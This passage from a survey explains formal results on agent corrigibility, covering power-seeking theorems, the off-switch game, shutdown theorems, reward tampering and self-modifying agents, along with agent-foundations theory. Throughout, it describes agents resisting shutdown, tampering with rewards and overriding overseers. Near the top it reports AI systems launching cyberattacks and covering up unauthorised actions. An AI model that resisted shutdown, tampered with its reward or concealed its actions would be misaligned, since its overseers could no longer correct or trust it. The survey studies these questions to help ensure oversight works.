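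Fixes for a known problem often work beyond the setting in which they were developed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

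Anthropic's experience since then has been less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had launched cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

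Lindsey gives an overall judgement without failure rates, while Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments on older models. Their accounts are compatible because the experiments also found that some training carries over and some does not. At present, developers can find out what carries over only by testing the model after training, and those tests have the same weaknesses as other tests.

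## What do theorems about goal-directed agents predict?

Tests and proofs for one system have to be repeated for the next. A theorem about every agent that pursues goals well would also apply to systems nobody has built yet, and to agents too capable to test fully. Researchers have proved several such theorems, but each describes an idealised agent, so its value for deployment depends on how closely a real system matches the ideal.

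### Coherence theorems

Much of this work assumes that a capable agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it has four conditions:

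1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.

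An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not identify the function or show that any real agent meets the conditions.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that a capable agent will have coherent preferences, because an agent without them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It then has A again and is £3 poorer.

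The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that no theorem shows every agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a strategy worse than another available one. He disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between two delivery contracts, A and B, and adding £1 to A does not change this. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, which the extra £1 would break. The agent might swap "A plus £1" for B, then B for plain A, and lose £1. But it can avoid this loss and keep its incomplete preferences by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

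Some critics replied that coherence arguments were only meant to show that avoiding a particular kind of waste requires a particular kind of consistency. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) gives a modest example in which an agent cares only about the final state of a predictable process. If the agent could reach any state but always stays where it starts, its behaviour fits only with valuing every state equally. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that there is pressure towards goal-directedness, but not a logical necessity.

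Even a correct coherence theorem would let us predict little about an agent's behaviour unless we also knew what the agent values. If utility can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history. An engineer who learns that a cart maximises some utility function still doesn't know whether it will brake.

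### Power-seeking

Some theorems try to predict behaviour without knowing the goal. They build on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that resources, and staying switched on, help with a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy. Here is a small example with a warehouse cart:

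```
start
 ├── switch off ──> off
 └── stay on
      ├──> dock
      └──> aisle
```

The cart stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so if only long-run reward matters, it should head for the one with the highest reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3:

| Off | Dock | Aisle | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
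| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of two, it would be best in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, which considers every possible way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, if the agent could settle in at least one state other than "off", then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up somewhere other than "off" as favour ending up there.

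They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over possible reward functions. V(s) is the total reward the agent can get from s under the best policy, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward loses value with each step of delay: at γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90%. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. "Stay on" has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

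The theorem is correct, but it counts reward functions and gives no information about which ones developers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to nearly optimal policies. But in the same year Turner argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training with rewards does not generally produce an agent that aims to maximise reward. If so, theorems about optimal policies are weak evidence about how trained agents will behave.

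Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result of the counting argument depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the cart's "off" state with 98 harmless standby modes, which it can switch between but never leave. Standby modes now make up 98 of the 100 end states, so by the same argument most carts will put themselves on standby. If this is a poor reason to expect a cart to go on standby, the original count is also a poor reason to expect it to resist being switched off. Thorstad adds that keeping options open need not mean disempowering people, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that an agent could lose options by having fewer people to interact with.

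*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, takes training into account. It assumes that training determines an agent's rewards only as far as they affect its behaviour in familiar states, and that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. Suppose the agent is then in an unfamiliar situation where it could shut down. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another, equally likely function. If the agent is patient enough, this new function favours staying on. When there are many states the agent can keep returning to, shutdown becomes improbable.

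In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the second assumption because agents apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Kutasov and colleagues' mixed results suggest that training carries over to new cases only partly.

These theorems explain how an agent could come to avoid shutdown without anyone intending it. A safety engineer can use them to identify a hazard to investigate, but they don't provide a failure rate.

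### World models inside capable agents

Other theorems concern what a capable agent must know. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment.

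They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps in order, such as "reach the dock, then the gate". For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

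√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method infers a probability from the cart's choices. Suppose a warehouse gate opens on 90% of attempts. Researchers ask the cart either to make the gate open more than k times in 100 attempts or to make it open k times or fewer, and the cart's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent cart chooses the first goal when k is 50 and the second when k is 99. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability that the gate opens, without anyone having to look at the cart's weights.

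With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for this gate is at most 4.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the maximum error is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare transitions, but these often matter most for safety.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models still had a low average error. They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of the environment's transition probabilities.

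They suggest extracting an agent's world model to check its plans. This could help with Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, which needs a world model for every domain. Extraction would be hard for an office assistant, because nobody can list the states of an office, let alone test every transition. The theorem also shows only that the information in a world model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan or what the agent will plan to do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything.

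### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

If nobody can predict an agent's goals, people need to be able to stop it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They wanted an agent that does its job normally until someone presses a button, then shuts down. It must not try to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds must behave the same way.

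One approach Soares and colleagues studied, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose a cart values working at 10 and being off at 0. It gains by disabling its shutdown button. If the designers raise the value of being off to 15, it gains by pressing the button itself. If they instead add exactly 10 whenever somebody presses the button, the cart has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to protect the button. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the cart's utility by 0.1, the cart will leave it broken. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

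Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from an agent that wants whatever its human overseer wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
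- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

A perfect overseer's decision can only help, so the agent has no reason to disable its off switch. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e,

which beats switching off only while e is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that is more confident in its action tolerates fewer mistakes:

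| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

An agent that is certain its action is good will override an overseer who ever makes mistakes. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is certain and wrong would override its overseer for the same reason.

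Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the AI have different information. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer less, even when they share a goal. So a better display for the overseer would not necessarily make an agent defer more.

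In all these games, the agent has the same goal as the overseer. If training produced a different goal, the overseer's decision would give the agent no information about how to achieve it, so the agent would lose its reason to defer. The off-switch game shows why a well-designed agent should accept oversight, but it doesn't cover agents whose design has failed, which are the ones people most need to be able to switch off.

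### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, whatever its goal. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to cause it. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0, these options have expected values of 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent the press. It would make the same choice if it valued staying on only 0.01 more than being off, because interfering has no downside in this example.

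Thornley proves three theorems:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and a more patient one will pay more.

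The first theorem's main conditions are that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not mind interfering with the button as such. The theorems do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Engineers can be sure an agent will leave its button alone only if they make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions.

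Thorstad argues that many agents would violate the last of these. An agent asked to shut down learns that people expect something bad to happen if it continues. If it cares about human preferences, it would therefore comply, much as a dog may want to eat something but drop it when told. Thorstad argues that anyone who concludes that agents will resist even when their actions would be catastrophic has to show that the agents would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

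This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorems to argue that AI threatens human extinction. It is less useful to a company that wants to deploy an agent, because the company needs positive evidence that its agent will stop. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence for language-model agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, turns records of ordinary tasks into shutdown tests.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

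Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so it would want to do well in the next hour if it had an hour, and well in the next day if it had a day, but would not prefer the day to the hour. Because this is a preferential gap and not indifference, a small improvement to the longer trajectory would not make the agent prefer it. Anyone defending this design has to answer the money-pump arguments, which is one reason Thornley's objection to coherence theorems matters in practice.

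Researchers train such agents by reducing the reward for trajectory lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent should then learn to choose randomly between lengths and to perform well at whichever length it gets. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to postpone shutdown. The agents scored close to the maximum both for randomising between lengths and for collecting coins within each length.

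Thorstad objects that agents designed this way achieve less. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or 100 if it first postpones shutdown. An ordinary agent postpones it and gets 100, while one that postpones it only half the time averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues are aware that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. Some of the loss is intended, because the design is meant to stop agents from prolonging their own operation. But prolonging it can also be part of the job, as when a warehouse cart recharges its battery, and designers would need a way to allow this while still preventing the kind they don't want.

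*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from both approaches. It treats shutdown as a game between a human and an uncertain AI, and requires that the AI's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown instructions not affect each other.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose final goal is to be shut down, the opposite of a neutral agent. Designers would keep the off button out of its reach and let it earn shutdown by doing useful work. If it became capable enough to escape their control, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, for example with threats. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, but the agent would still have a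 motive to look dangerous.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of zero, tamper with its reward to make it permanently higher than any honest reward, or reach disasters that the reward function wrongly scores as good. An agent that maximises reward would tamper rather than shut down.

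Nayebi's solution scores five things separately, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen so that no gain from the task can justify acting without approval.

For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 43 the difference is 86 points. Under Nayebi's conditions, truthfulness, caution and the task can together offset at most 85 of these points, so the agent always waits. The weighted sum is itself a single number, so the impossibility result would also apply to it if the agent could tamper with it. Nayebi's design avoids this by hard-wiring the five scores.

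The theorem also allows for errors in learned scores and in planning. For a single decision,

P(failure) ≤ C × ε,

where ε combines the two kinds of error and C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example, C is about 2.3, so an error of 0.01 points would limit the failure probability to 2.3%. Widening the gaps reduces C, but larger weights also magnify any errors in the scores.

An agent that waits for a person to approve every action is not an autonomous system. This design could suit an assistant that proposes a few important actions a day, but not a car or a power-grid controller.

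Nayebi extends the theorem to sequences of decisions, including decisions to create other agents, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes. Since the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight, γ must be below 1/9. This means the agent values a reward one step away less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, so it barely plans ahead. Thornley's third theorem, by contrast, concerns agents patient enough to be useful.

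Nayebi also has a theorem about whether people benefit overall, which builds on *Human Control* (2023) by Carey and Everitt. That paper proves that an agent benefits people on average if it obeys, its overseer stops it whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping is not harmful in itself. For many decisions in a row, Nayebi's version gives a useful bound only if the expected task score always equals its maximum possible value. Even then, the formula allows no error.

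If an attacker can rewrite the agent, the hard-wired scores no longer protect anyone. Nayebi uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide, for every rewritten agent, whether it will ever misbehave. He therefore recommends repeated audits. Each audit covers a limited number of steps, so auditors would have to finish the next one before the agent had taken all the steps covered by the last.

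## What is unsolved about agents that reason about and change themselves?

An attacker might rewrite an agent, but an agent could also rewrite itself, or build a replacement, to do its job better. A proof about the old program does not cover the new one, so someone has to decide whether to trust the new program, and in a fully autonomous system the agent itself must decide. Researchers in agent foundations usually approach this problem by starting with an ideal agent that cannot change itself.

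### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of the best possible general-purpose learner. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI picks the action with the highest average total reward, assuming it will also choose as well as possible at every later step.

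Suppose only two programs fit all of a cart's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. If it predicts a reward of 1 for taking a shortcut and the longer one predicts −20, the shortcut's expected reward is (8 − 20)/9, or about −1.3. If the usual route's expected reward is 0, the cart will keep to that route.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's weights. Another agent can do better in a particular environment. *The New AI* says that AIXI is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak standard, since an agent can meet it by beating each rival in a single bizarre environment.

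The weights matter a great deal, and they depend on the programming language, which determines which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" choice of weights that makes the agent almost certain it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent then sticks to that policy and never finds out that its belief was wrong.

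Two of AIXI's assumptions fail for every real machine. First, AIXI needs unlimited computation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Second, AIXI stands outside its environment. It considers only computable environments, and none of them can contain AIXI because AIXI itself is not computable. A cart built on this assumption could learn that a flooded aisle stops its wheels, but it could not represent the possibility that the water will destroy the processor that chooses its actions.

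### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that funded much of the early research in agent foundations. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and they group the resulting problems under four headings:

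| Problem area | Why it arises | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | The agent's choice is itself a fact about the world | A cart that can predict its own choice has to work out what would happen if it chose differently |
| Embedded world models | The agent is smaller than the world | The cart's computer cannot store an exact model of a warehouse that contains the computer |
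| Robust delegation | The agent can build, or become, something more capable | The cart's planner writes a better planner and has to decide whether to use it |
| Subsystem alignment | Parts of the agent may pursue goals of their own | A route-finding program saves time by taking risks that the planner would reject |

The decision theory problem appears in the standard formula for conditional probability. To compare actions, an agent calculates how likely each outcome is if it takes each action:

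P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action).

If the agent knows it will not take an action, the formula gives 0/0 for that action, so the agent cannot evaluate it. AIXI avoids this because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

### Löb's theorem and the approval of a copy

Robust delegation has a surprisingly simple hard case. Suppose a cart's controller, A, takes an action only after proving that it is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. An engineer offers A a faster controller, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. A tries to prove that B is safe:

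1. A reads B's code and proves that if B takes an action x, then T proves "x is safe".
2. To approve B, A has to prove that if B takes x, then x is safe.
3. A therefore needs a link between the two: if T proves "x is safe", then x is safe. It needs this link for every action B might consider.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why A cannot get it. Writing □P for "T proves P", Löb's theorem is

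if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

So T can prove the link only for actions that it can already prove safe. If A could prove the link for every action, including driving into a worker, T would also prove that driving into a worker is safe. A consistent system, one that never proves a contradiction, cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A could approve B by proving each of B's possible actions safe in advance, but A would then have already done B's work.

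The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

1. If S has a proof, then T proves "if T proves S, then P", because that is what S means. T also proves that S has a proof, by checking it. Together these give a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
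3. Step 2 is the sentence S, so T has now proved S.
4. S has a proof, so by step 2, P is true.

Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose badly. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent may take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The second half of P is then true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The agent's system can therefore prove that P is true if P has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it then proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

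Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, have the same difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that they become inconsistent once they allow sentences like S, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

### Partial solutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

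One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent can prove less than the one before, and after ten replacements the last agent cannot approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a way to keep the same system throughout. Each agent proves only that its goal will hold for κ more steps, where κ is an unspecified number, and trusts its successor for κ − 1.

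A different approach limits what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but take no actions, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

Loosening the requirement for proof can lead to the opposite problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a cart has to recharge at some point, but no particular day is urgent. Each morning it puts the job off because it trusts its future self to recharge, so it never does. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a good theory has to avoid both this baseless trust and the inconsistency that comes from an agent trusting all its own proofs.

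Newer work studies agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Their example of why this helps is a bet on a fair coin. On heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because by then paying only loses money. Before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to change.

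Demski and colleagues prove that, under severe conditions, an agent able to modify itself never strictly prefers an action that does so. Each modification must change only one of the agent's responses and must not trigger further modifications. The agent must also not underestimate the value of its own future choice, even though it doesn't yet know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

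The theorem also leaves gaps that matter for safety. An agent that does not prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent and do it anyway, and the theorem protects bad goals as well as good ones. It also assumes that self-modification is a special kind of action whose effects are certain. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

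### Logical induction

AIXI and most Bayesian agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A real agent might know a successor's complete code and still be unsure what the successor will do, because it has not had time to work that out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of how to assign probabilities in this situation. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this theory the crown jewel of research on the subject.

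The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70p means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover runs in the background and gradually settles sentences. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares according to any strategy they can calculate efficiently. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion is that

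no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market sells shares in a long series of sentences of the form "the new planner finishes problem n within a minute". Nine in ten turn out to be true, with no pattern that an efficient trader could find. If the price stayed at 50p, a trader who bought one share in each sentence would make an average profit of 40p per share, indefinitely. The criterion rules this out, so the market's prices must eventually approach 90p.

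*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main existence theorem, that for any such theorem prover, a computer program can generate prices that meet the criterion. In the limit, these prices obey the laws of probability and stay above zero for sentences the prover can neither prove nor refute. The theory also covers an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, which is why researchers who study successor trust are interested in it.

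None of this limits how bad the agent's next decision can be. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so errors on those days do not violate the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An engineer could therefore fix a logical inductor's probability that a faulty planner is safe at 100% for the first million days, and it would still be a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". This is a serious problem for updateless agents, which base their decisions on those early beliefs.

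### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent's guarantees usually require the true environment to be on its list of possibilities from the start, as in Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm. An agent smaller than its environment cannot meet this requirement in full. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, addresses the problem, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Where the agent has no basis for a single probability distribution, it uses a set of them and judges each action by the worst one in the set:

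value of an action = lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working learner of this kind. In one test, the agent chooses between two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, possibly because of an adversary. The worst case is 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, so the agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per pull. A Bayesian agent that treated all values in each range as equally likely would also pull lever 2, so the method's only advantage here is that nobody has to choose a prior.

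A second experiment shows a larger difference. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the 70% lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The regret figures compare the agent with someone who knows which kind of world it is in.

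| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects the agent when its prior would have been badly wrong, but leads to about a hundred times as much regret when the world is usually safe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior does just as well as the cautious agent in risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent also knew that a trap was possible. Its guarantee fails if the truth lies outside its set of distributions, although the set does not have to describe the world exactly.

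The framework can also handle environments that react to an agent's policy, as human drivers react to a cautious autonomous car. Aryal and colleagues test this with a version of Newcomb's problem, the classic example. An open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth an average of 10α dollars, and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1. The closed box alone is better when α is above 55%, and their agent chose accordingly. But the agent had nothing to learn, because it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

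These experiments involve single choices with a few possible outcomes, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The theory has gone further, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, extends a general theory of regret bounds to worst-case reasoning over sets. Unlike the logical induction criterion, a regret bound can apply to a stated number of rounds. The paper's algorithm also forms its beliefs through a market of bettors, and Kosoy's post *New Paper* presents this as a close connection between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction.

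### Reflective oracles

A further difficulty is that agents may never finish predicting one another. Suppose one cart's goal is to follow a second cart into an aisle, and the second's goal is to have an aisle to itself. If each simulates the other to predict it, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation ever ends.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers such questions without simulation. A program can query it about whether any program, including one that uses the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above some value p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p,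 so here it tosses a fair coin and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that an oracle with this property exists for all programs at once. With such an oracle, the two carts would each choose an aisle at random, which is also the standard answer in game theory.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The grain of truth problem is to find a set of beliefs under which learning agents assign some probability to each other's true behaviour from the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

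AIXI with a reflective oracle can be one of the environments it considers. A simpler attempt to put AIXI inside its world has it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that this variant can fail to learn an environment that only repeats the agent's last action. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so we don't know whether the agent would ever cause the failure itself.

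Wyeth and Hutter consider the oracle version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A program can approximate it with a series of guesses that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. But the approach still assumes unlimited computation, which is a serious limitation. An agent that can already compute everything has little to gain from a faster successor, and Wyeth and Hutter say the assumption makes it unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

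### MIRI's withdrawal and the remaining researchers

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority and closed its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) said that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it now considered human extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI. Because MIRI's stated reason was slow progress, the closure is not evidence that the theorems are wrong or that the problems have been solved. MIRI still supports some technical research, and MIRI (2025) describes its current work as raising the alarm about the race to build superintelligent AI.

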